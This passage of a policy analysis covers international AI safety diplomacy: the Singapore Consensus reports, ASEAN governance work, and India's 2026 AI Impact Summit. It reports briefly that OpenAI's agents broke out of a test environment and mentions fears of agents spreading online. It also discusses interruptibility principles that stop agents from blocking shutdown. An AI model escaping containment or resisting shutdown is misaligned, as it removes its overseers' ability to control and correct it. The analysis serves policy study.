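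The scientists want tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, ways to verify the AI systems that do the checking, and written reasoning from models that stays accurate enough for people to monitor. They also want secure ways for outside authorities to learn about powerful models that companies use only internally. This priority was timely because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal.

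Unlike the 2025 report, the 2026 report has no separate entry on keeping risky systems securely contained. It covers the subject mostly through "sandboxing", which means confining an agent to a restricted environment. The change probably came from reorganising the text, but the timing was unfortunate, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in the month the report came out.

The scientists still judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause a full loss of control. But they described a credible fear that some agents could soon spread through the internet like an invasive species.

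### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report collects what governments and companies already recommend for agents and sorts it into ten principles.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Link every action to a particular agent and the person who authorised it |
| Auditability | Keep records that reveal tampering and let people reconstruct what happened |
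| Validated deployment | Match tests and release conditions to the agent's autonomy and setting |
| Adversarial resilience | Withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| Multi-agent stability | Prevent failures that arise when agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | Check that an agent still behaves as it did when it was approved |
| Interruptibility | Let people pause, stop or reverse an agent in ways it cannot block |
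| Legibility | Make an agent's plans and choices understandable |
| Human oversight | Require human decisions where an action is risky or hard to undo |

Much of this also appears in Singapore's own agentic framework, which is cited under six of the ten principles. Since IMDA wrote that framework and also helped run the exchange, those citations are weak evidence that the world is converging on Singapore's approach. The evidence from elsewhere is better. On interruptibility, for example, EU law requires a way to stop high-risk systems, and a Chinese framework calls for "one-click control". Huawei forbids agents on its operating system from disabling the back button, and OpenAI's guidance is that an agent should be unable to stop a user from shutting it down. An international standard on interruptibility looks achievable.

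Other principles are harder to put into practice. Anthropic and Perplexity both warned US officials that human oversight is weaker when approval becomes a formality. Methods for preventing failures among groups of agents are still at an early stage.

Records that agents could not alter would at least have made the Hugging Face incident easier to investigate. But the ten principles are limited to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. A company could follow all of them without addressing agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals, which is one of the main ways people could lose control of AI.

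### When rivals gain from sharing

Both reports rely on the idea of an "area of mutual interest", meaning safety research or information that competitors can share because everyone benefits and nobody gives up much. The idea draws on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Bengio co-wrote that paper, as did Mindermann, one of the lead writers of the Consensus.

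A good precedent comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Not all safety research is so easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks:

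- the work could make AI more dangerous everywhere
- it could help a rival catch up
- it could expose sensitive information
- it could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

Incident reporting does well against this list. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escape a test through a flaw in software that American companies also use. The company can warn the Americans about the flaw without explaining how it trained its model, and it benefits if they share similar warnings. Song and colleagues compared this to aircraft manufacturers, which share accident data although they compete for sales. The comparison is imperfect because a plane crash is public and an agent's escape may not be, so an AI company has more opportunity to keep quiet. The companies would also have to fix the flaw before the details spread.

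Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities are a much harder case. Testers need them to find out whether a model could help design a weapon, but attackers could use them to get that help. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can also reveal what a government knows about such weapons. Song and colleagues acknowledged that these methods could be too sensitive to share, but suggested that a country could still warn others that a model is dangerous. This is a sensible compromise, but a rival would have to take the warning on trust, and governments that distrust each other have the greatest need for evidence.

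### Have the reports changed anything?

Singapore's own diplomacy shows the clearest signs of influence. On 24 September 2026, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told a forum on ties with China that countries could find common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting even if they regulate AI differently, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

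Both proposals closely resemble the scientists' areas of mutual interest, and officials from Tan's ministry took part in both exchanges, so the reports may well have helped to shape the proposals. But others had also called for incident reporting, and the Hugging Face incident gave Singapore an obvious reason to propose it regardless of the reports.

Influence on funding and standards is harder to establish. The 2026 report lists no grants, standards or joint projects that grew out of the first one, though it would have been a natural place to list them. It is intended to inform research funding and policy, and it adds a guide that sorts the research by policy problem, such as child safety or cyber misuse. The companion report could help standards bodies because it shows where American, Chinese, European and Singaporean guidance already overlaps.

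Neither report is binding. The scientists set no budgets or deadlines and assigned none of the work to any institution. They also excluded policy research, which includes the most contentious questions, such as who may build the most powerful models and when a government should be able to stop them.

This kind of consensus is arguably easy to reach, because almost any AI researcher can support more research, especially if the list is long enough to include their own field. Prioritising the items requires real choices, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that contributors disagreed about how to do it. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. If so, a better research agenda addresses only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part.

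The organisers present the agreement as a starting point. IMDA argues that countries need to cooperate because resources for safety research are limited and AI companies are moving quickly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes the first report as a "living document" and a foundation for talks between scientists and policymakers. Balakrishnan made a similar case at the UN for starting with science, CNA reported.

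This case is fairly persuasive for a first meeting. American and Chinese researchers benefit from sharing a vocabulary and knowing each other before a crisis, and far fewer of them would probably have attended a meeting that demanded binding promises. The case becomes less persuasive each time a meeting leads to no funding, data or joint experiments. A third report could partly answer the objection by ranking its priorities and listing what each participating institution had funded or shared since the second.

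## How far does Singapore lead Southeast Asia and other small states on AI policy?

Singapore leads Southeast Asia in writing AI guidance, but not in making binding rules or hosting regional institutions. It chairs ASEAN's working group on AI, and much of the region's main AI guide comes from Singapore's own framework. Vietnam, however, has passed a binding AI law, and Malaysia proposed and hosts the region's AI safety network. There is little evidence so far that the regional guidance has changed what companies or governments do.

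### How ASEAN makes AI policy

ASEAN's 11 members decide by consensus, so any government can hold up a proposal it strongly dislikes. ASEAN has no regulator that could fine a company, and members carry out agreements through their own laws and agencies. A working group drafts texts on AI, senior officials review them, and digital ministers approve them at a yearly meeting. National leaders make larger decisions, such as creating the safety network.

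Singapore's IMDA chairs the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance. ASEAN set up the group in March 2024, following a recommendation in a guide whose drafting IMDA had also led. In January 2025, ministers expanded the group's role to coordinating all of ASEAN's AI initiatives, including work on safety and standards, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. The group is also ASEAN's main contact on AI for outside parties, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026*.

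Singapore started early on AI policy, so it usually has a finished draft to bring to meetings, which gives it a lot of influence over the result. But the draft has to suit every member, including some with very few officials who work on AI. This favours voluntary guidance that each country can adopt at its own pace.

### What the ASEAN guide took from Singapore

Digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The voluntary guide is for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, such as systems that score loan applications or recommend products (ASEAN, 2024). In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, welcomed the guide's light-touch approach and contrasted it with the EU's AI Act.

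The central chapter closely follows PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the second edition of Singapore's first AI framework. (PDPC is Singapore's data protection commission, a role that IMDA holds.) Both documents divide the subject into the same four areas, with one-sentence descriptions that are identical apart from punctuation. Both also use high-speed financial trading and driverless cars as examples of cases where a person could not realistically approve every decision.

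| Feature | Singapore's framework, 2020 | ASEAN's guide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Internal governance, human involvement, operations, communication | The same four |
| Principles | Two: decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric | Seven, including security and safety, privacy, accountability and robustness |
| Human oversight | Three degrees of human control, chosen by weighing how likely and how severe a harm is | The same method, with minimal, medium and high risk levels added |
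| Example of a person supervising AI | A driver using satellite navigation | A driver supervising a self-driving car |
| Audience | Organisations that deploy AI at scale | Developers and deployers, plus recommendations for governments |

The changes make the text more suitable for a region. ASEAN advised companies to allow for local values and for large differences in digital development between countries. It also advised governments to train workers, fund research and support start-ups, which a guide for companies would not need to cover. The risk levels make the advice a little firmer, because ASEAN recommended that a person keep full control wherever harm is likely and severe.

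Singapore also supplied many of the practical details. Three of the six case studies describe work in Singapore: a tool that predicts hospital bills, the government's rules for its own chatbots, and a learning system for schools. ASEAN also suggested using Singapore's AI Verify toolkit for testing.

It makes sense for ASEAN to borrow Singapore's framework, because a business operating in five ASEAN countries would rather follow one method than five, and Singapore had already tried this one on real companies. But ASEAN also inherited the framework's narrow view of risk. PDPC stated that the framework did not address catastrophic failure caused by a cyberattack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI. ASEAN added security advice, including incident response plans, but this was still meant for companies protecting their own systems.

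### The generative AI supplement

ASEAN ministers published a supplement on generative AI on 17 January 2025. It is also voluntary for member states (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*). Its recommendations are arranged under nine headings, from accountability and data to safety research and AI for the public good (ASEAN, 2025). Singapore's generative AI framework, released in May 2024, has the same nine headings in the same order.

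Southeast Asia is adopting Singapore's ideas faster than before. Singapore's 2020 framework took about four years to become an ASEAN guide, while its generative AI framework took only eight months. If ASEAN keeps to the faster pace, a regional version of Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents should appear soon.

The supplement is also less dominated by Singapore. Only one of its four case studies, a testing project run by the AI Verify Foundation, is Singaporean. The others cover a Vietnamese language model, a Thai one and the consulting firm Accenture's internal programme. ASEAN wrote the supplement for policymakers, who decide which recommendations to turn into national policy.

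Most of the risks it covers are familiar, such as deepfakes, bias, leaks of private data and false answers. ASEAN discussed frontier and systemic risks separately, as matters for future consideration, because they were "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". This was a weak reason even in 2025, because a model developed in California can be used to attack a hospital in Jakarta even though no ASEAN country builds frontier models. Since the Hugging Face incident, the passage looks badly out of date.

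### Malaysia's safety network

Malaysia led work on the region's newest AI institution, an AI safety network that it made one of its economic priorities as ASEAN chair in 2025. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), commended Malaysia's leadership and called the network the first of its kind to have a region's endorsement. National leaders adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN (2025).

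Digital ministers still had to settle how the ASEAN AI Safety Network would operate and who would pay for it, with Malaysia preparing the proposal, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi in January 2026. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, then announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The plan also included a governing council of senior ASEAN officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network expected launch 2026*.

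In Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026), Gobind described the ASEAN AI Safety Network as a platform for building skills, preparing regulators and developing safeguards. Members are also meant to share knowledge and coordinate research. These functions are useful, but a country could perform all of them without testing a model. So far, there is more documentation of the network's plans than of its work, and its name may lead readers to overestimate its technical ability.

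The network's work also overlaps with that of Singapore's working group, whose wider mandate already included safety. The two could run similar workshops for the same officials. It would be better for the network to find out what members need and bring them together, while Singapore's AI safety institute helps with testing. The institute has already led joint tests in several of the region's languages, and Malaysia would gain little by building the same skills from scratch.

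The network also gives Malaysia more say in which outside powers the region works with. Malaysia, unlike Singapore, was a founding member of China's WAICO. In November 2026 it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Singapore works with China too, as well as with the United States, so the two countries aren't simply aligned with rival powers. Still, Malaysia's actions mean that Singapore isn't the only ASEAN country trying to shape the region's AI diplomacy.

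### The digital economy agreement

ASEAN's only binding agreement that covers AI, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), is mainly about trade. Members began negotiating it in September 2023 and signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026. Thailand, not Singapore, chaired the negotiating committee, according to Business Today's *ASEAN To Formalise Digital Economy Framework At November Summit* (2026).

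DEFA sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* reports that it is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, hoped to have the first projects ready by then. National approvals could still delay it in some countries. Before the signing, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify it.

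AI is a small part of the agreement. In its statement on concluding the negotiations, ASEAN (2026) mentioned AI only as an example of an emerging technology, in a list that also included online safety and the movement of skilled workers. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), had described the provisions on emerging technologies as frameworks for cooperation. The agreement therefore probably commits governments to cooperate on AI without requiring much of AI developers. Countries that are ready can start on some projects before the others, which makes agreement easier but will leave gaps.

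DEFA also protects source code, according to Biometric Update's *ASEAN digital economy pact puts cross-border identity on the agenda*, and this clause could matter more for AI safety than the agreement's AI provisions. Such clauses in trade agreements usually stop governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over their code before they can sell their products, with some exceptions for regulators. If DEFA's clause works this way, the breadth of its exceptions could affect how easily an ASEAN government can inspect an AI system after a serious incident.

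### Singapore's year in the chair

Singapore takes over the ASEAN chair from the Philippines for 2027. The chair hosts the summits and shapes the agenda, and Malaysia showed how much a determined chair can start in a year. But Singapore's announced priorities are mostly about using AI. In June, Josephine Teo told a conference in Jakarta that Singapore would help small businesses, workers and governments use AI better. She said it would also pay for shared language models and governance toolkits, make it easier to move data across borders, and align members' approaches to governing AI (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

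Teo spoke a month before the Hugging Face incident, so the agenda may since have changed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's October proposal for an international pilot on reporting AI incidents would be an obvious addition, especially since the generative AI supplement already recommends incident reporting. The eleven governments would not need a new treaty to agree on a common reporting form and a list of contacts, which they could use in an emergency.

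Teo may have more trouble persuading Singapore's neighbours of her argument about "AI sovereignty". She warned that few countries can realistically own everything from chips to applications, and said they should aim instead to govern AI well and choose their own partners. She is right about the cost, but the neighbours are partly worried about depending on others, which could include Singapore.

Many of ASEAN's digital ministers told Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, in January 2026 that they wanted AI that reflects their own languages and doesn't rely too heavily on foreign systems, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative*. Cambodia agreed to work with Japan on a model for Khmer, its official language. Singapore already offers SEA-LION, a free model trained on Southeast Asian languages, which people have downloaded more than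 200,000 times. Cambodia's choice shows that Singapore has competition even in the area where it has most to offer, though it doesn't mean that Cambodia rejected SEA-LION.

### The Forum of Small States

Singapore's influence reaches beyond Asia through the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries that it founded at the UN in 1992. Singapore also convenes the group's digital branch, the Digital Forum of Small States. On 30 May 2024, Singapore and Rwanda announced that they would lead work on an AI governance playbook for its members (The New Times, *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states*). They launched it at the UN on 22 September.

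The playbook collects examples of how members have put AI strategies and policies into practice. It covers governance, safety, effects on society and ways to benefit from AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*. According to Rajah & Tann's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*, it starts from problems that small states share: little money, small domestic markets, limited data and few AI specialists.

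Singapore has the second of these problems but is much richer than most of the group, so its solutions may not transfer well. A country with three AI specialists can't copy an agency that writes frameworks, builds testing tools and accredits testing firms. Rwanda's role as joint leader should help, because its budget and institutions are closer to those of many other members. Collections of good practice also tend to leave out failures, and learning about failures is often more useful to a government with no money to waste.

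Small states need training and exercises as well as a playbook if their officials are to act on a warning about a dangerous model. Singapore provides some training for the region. In September 2025 it hosted a programme for AI policy leaders, run with Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, alongside a meeting of the ASEAN working group. Google knows a great deal about AI but has an interest in how these officials regulate it. Singapore's AI safety institute could teach the parts on testing and incidents, where that conflict of interest matters most.

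### Has anyone followed?

Vietnam is the clearest example of a neighbour choosing a different approach from Singapore's. Its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The law classifies AI systems by risk and imposes binding duties on those who provide and use them. The ASEAN guide also has risk levels, but the EU's AI Act is at least as likely to have been the model. Vietnam could pass the law without breaking with ASEAN because the guide does not affect national laws. It had endorsed the guide's voluntary approach with the other ASEAN members, but later decided that it needed something stronger.

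If Vietnam's law works, other ASEAN members could start to copy Vietnam instead of Singapore. They would see whether binding duties drive companies away, as Singapore's government fears, or whether companies comply. Either result would be useful to Singapore, which is still deciding whether to tighten its own rules for high-risk AI.

Singapore has clearly influenced AI policy texts. RSIS (2025) describes it as positioning itself as a convenor and "norm-setter", which is fair, although RSIS is a Singaporean institution. It is much harder to show that Singapore has changed what companies and officials do. The companies in the ASEAN guide's case studies had adopted their practices before the guide existed, so they aren't evidence of its effects. A government's endorsement of the guide also doesn't show whether its officials use it.

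Fong (2024), an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, argued that the guide should be a basis for deeper regional engagement. It has done fairly well by that standard, since it led to both the working group and the supplement. Better evidence of practical change would be a regulator in Thailand or Indonesia writing parts of the guide into its own rules, or a company delaying a product because it failed a test the guide recommends. ASEAN could easily check for such changes by asking members each year what they have adopted and publishing the answers. As chair of both ASEAN and the working group in 2027, Singapore would be well placed to propose this annual survey.

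## What did India achieve as host of the 2026 AI Impact Summit?

India persuaded 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, to endorse a joint declaration on AI in February 2026. No earlier summit in the series had won the support of more than about 60 countries. But the declaration calls for almost no action by the countries that endorsed it, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. AI companies made two voluntary promises at the summit, neither of them about severe risk. India also launched several platforms to help poorer countries use AI, but there is little public evidence so far that anyone relies on them.

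### How India designed the summit

The AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February and was the first in the series held in a developing country. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government and about 600,000 visitors in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India* put attendance at nearly 300,000. The venue was open to the public for the first couple of days, so neither attendance figure is a good measure of the summit's diplomacy.

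The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME, in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that China was almost absent in a week that included Chinese New Year. Some delegates missed their own panels because of queues, and the three chief executives spoke to a hall that was more than half empty after organisers restricted entry at short notice.

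India organised the agenda around three themes, which it called "sutras": people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, or "chakras", covered skills, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, and resilience and energy. Brazil and Japan chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, and the Netherlands and Indonesia chaired the one on economic growth and social good. Safety, which had been the whole subject of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, was part of one group's work in New Delhi.

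Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the lead organisers, explained the shift away from safety in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). He said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that, although risks remained, the worst had not happened in the past two years. He gave three goals for the summit: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as the world's provider of AI services, and widening access to computing, data and algorithms. The second goal was essentially a sales pitch, but France had also used its Paris summit a year earlier to promote its own industry. That summit had already moved the series away from safety, and India continued the shift.

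Singh's argument that the worst had not come true was weak even in February. Two quiet years are poor evidence about the danger from new models, because the models of those years were much less capable. Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. The Hugging Face incident followed five months later.

### What the declaration commits states to

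The official text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has a short section for each of the seven groups. In most sections, the endorsing states "take note of" or "recognize" a project the summit produced. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The states describe themselves as committed only to advancing their "shared aspirations" for the benefits of AI.

The section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to addressing severe risk. States note that it remains important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" more deeply. They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The section does not cover loss of control, weapons, testing before release or what governments should do in an emergency.

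Negotiators had settled this wording before the leaders arrived. A revised draft dated 10 February, which EU officials circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. So negotiators did not drop safety in a last-minute bargain to win US or Chinese support, although they may have dropped it from an earlier draft.

Published counts of endorsers differ because some joined late. When India released the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The ministry's list now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The endorsers include Singapore, all five permanent members of the Security Council, and enemies such as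 Russia and Ukraine.

The United States endorsed the declaration a day after Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions are compatible because the declaration imposes no binding rules.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025. Britain objected that it was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. The New Delhi text goes no further than the Paris statement on either subject. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing different approaches to AI. That is partly fair, since getting rivals to sign anything takes skill, but a text with fewer demands is also easier to sign.

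### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the companies made two promises. One is to publish anonymised summaries of how people use their AI, so that governments and researchers can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The other is to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected.

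The promise on languages could help with safety. Singapore's tests found that some attacks on AI applications work much better in regional languages than in English, so a company that properly tested its safeguards in Hindi or Telugu would fill a gap in safety testing. But the stated aim is to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. A company could pursue that by checking whether its model gives good farming advice in Telugu, without checking whether it refuses to help with an attack.

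Companies had promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen that agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said they had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

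At least seven of the companies that signed in New Delhi had also signed in Seoul. Their Seoul promises presumably still stand, but the states' New Delhi declaration does not mention them or address whether the companies have kept them.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Catastrophic risk | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and India | Acknowledges concerns about frontier AI, including loss of control | Work together to address the risks |
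| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and Singapore but not China or India | Addressed through support for safety research and testing | Create or expand AI safety institutes and link them in a network |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | In extreme cases, a company will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't sufficiently reduce | Publish safety frameworks |
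| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations, including the US, China, India and Singapore | No mention | Take note of voluntary projects |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | 13 companies | Not a subject of either promise | Publish usage data and test in more languages |

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, but these match what the signatories asked for in the declarations.

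### What the summit offered poorer countries

Each working group produced at least one document or platform. Most of the figures for how many backers these had come from *India AI Summit*, a commentary by CPPR, a think tank in Kochi.

| Working group | Main product | Known backers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing tools | 22 countries and UNICEF |
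| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 22 countries |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI | – |
| Inclusion | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF |
| Skills | Principles for retraining workers | 24 countries |
| Science | Network of AI for Science Institutions | – |
| Resilience and energy | Principles for efficient AI | – |

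The Trusted AI Commons matters most for safety. It is meant to be an open library of benchmarks, auditing tools, ways to reduce bias, and methods for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group is supposed to meet twice a year. The backers include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check whether an AI system it is buying treats people fairly. Officials could adapt an existing benchmark from the Commons.

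An open library is much less suitable for tests of the most dangerous AI abilities, because attackers could use those tests too. Officials could still use the Commons to learn the basics of testing.

Before the summit, *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the Brazilian digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, listed this product as the "AI Safety Commons", but the final documents call it the Trusted AI Commons. The group that produced it had also planned a "global governance framework for AI", according to Transformer, but delivered a voluntary guidance note. Both changes suit the US government, which rejects global governance of AI, though there is no evidence that it asked for them.

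The Global AI Impact Commons is about using AI rather than testing it. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now on trial in African countries with similar legal systems. Each entry lists the money, staff and technology that a project needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether they could copy it. Singh and colleagues warned that the collection will become unreliable without permanent funding and regular updates, and suggested adding projects that failed. (Carnegie India helped to create it, so this is a friendly warning.)

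The declaration did not create a fund for poorer countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked technology companies to support one worth about $3 billion, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* Google announced a $30 million challenge for AI in government and another $30 million for AI in science. Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, Nolan reported.

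Much of the new money was for India itself. Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. Much of that money will therefore arrive later than Vaishnaw suggested. The investments may help India a great deal, but they do little for a country like Tanzania unless India shares the computing power.

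#### What India and the companies have delivered since

India has published the summit's main documents, which IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists. The OECD used the summit to launch a call for open-source testing tools, and its AI partnership planned to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, according to the OECD's (2026) summary of a council meeting. These are sensible first steps, but there is still no good public evidence that a regulator has used a tool from the Trusted AI Commons or that a government has copied a project from the Impact Commons. India's AI safety institute would be a natural home for the secretariat, but the government is still setting it up.

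The companies' promises are also hard to assess. Anthropic was already publishing data on how people use its models before the summit, so another such report would not show that the New Delhi commitments had changed anything. Better evidence would be another company's first usage report, or results from Indian-language tests that outsiders could check.

### Did India push safety aside?

Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors, and that none of it reached the official outcome. Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, complained that the word "safety" kept being left out of the titles of these meetings, Asianet Newsable reported. His co-founder Nicolas Miailhe had worried beforehand that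 having seven working groups would dilute what governments began at Bletchley.

The declaration shows that Brakel was right about loss of control. He was less right about child safety, because IndiaAI's list of outcomes includes a document on it. The Trusted AI Commons also covers some ordinary safety testing. India kept some safety work in the summit but left the most serious risks out of the only text that leaders endorsed.

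In July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior Indian foreign minister, told a UN meeting that the summit had reflected the principles of preserving human oversight, upholding human rights and preventing misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). None of these principles appears in the summit's declaration.

Defenders of the summit argue that a lasting agreement needs wider participation, and that most countries will not participate unless AI's benefits are on the agenda too. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India wrote that governance has to avoid entrenching the companies and countries that already control the technology. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that the summit had made it credible to talk about happiness and welfare. Two AI safety specialists, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Rachel Adams of the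 Global Centre on AI Governance, agreed that their field had neglected the Global South. Adams and several partners planned to use the summit to launch a Global South research network on AI safety.

This is a good argument for including legitimacy among the functions of any international system, but the summit's results support it only in part. The number of endorsing countries more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but India had broader support from Europe than from the countries it hoped to speak for. All 27 EU members endorsed, compared with only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. South Africa, Nigeria and six of ASEAN's 11 members, including Malaysia and Vietnam, did not. Their absence may not mean that they objected, since Nigeria backed the Trusted AI Commons.

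The documents are also weak on access. Nolan pointed out that the declaration does not address the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies. Tech Policy Press found no concrete commitments on open-source AI or shared digital resources. The declaration also includes no computing time or money for poorer countries. If India had secured either in return for giving up language on severe risk, defenders could call it a worthwhile trade.

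India may not have had to drop severe risk to get so many endorsements. The United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, although the United States had a different president then. A sentence recognising that people could lose control of AI would not have created a global regulator, so even the current US administration might have accepted it. The sentence would have given governments an agreed statement to build on when OpenAI's agents broke out in July.

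*Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), published in Organiser, a weekly close to India's ruling party, defends the voluntary frameworks as "necessary precursors to binding agreements". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, was more cautious. He called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements on safety. Voluntary texts can become firmer, but usually by being more precise about a problem that everyone has already named, and states did not name the problem in New Delhi.

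To meet both concerns, Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School has proposed that a small group of leading AI countries and companies handle the safety of advanced models, while a larger forum works on using AI for the public good. She doubts that an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has no advanced AI of its own. She is probably right, but two separate tracks would leave most countries out of decisions on a danger that affects them. Members of the larger forum would need at least a right to learn what the smaller group had found.

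### What passes to Switzerland

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside the UN's yearly AI for Good meeting. Switzerland's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The first continues India's agenda, and the second returns safety to the agenda, though safe use is a narrower subject than the safe development of frontier models. Zee News' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, also wants attention to international law and fundamental rights. The United Arab Emirates, Switzerland's partner for Geneva, will host in 2028.

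India will keep some influence through its ties with Switzerland and the secretariat of the Trusted AI Commons. The two countries have discussed trustworthy infrastructure, data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing, according to Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties*. These topics were mostly concerns of the New Delhi summit too, and they do not obviously include frontier safety.

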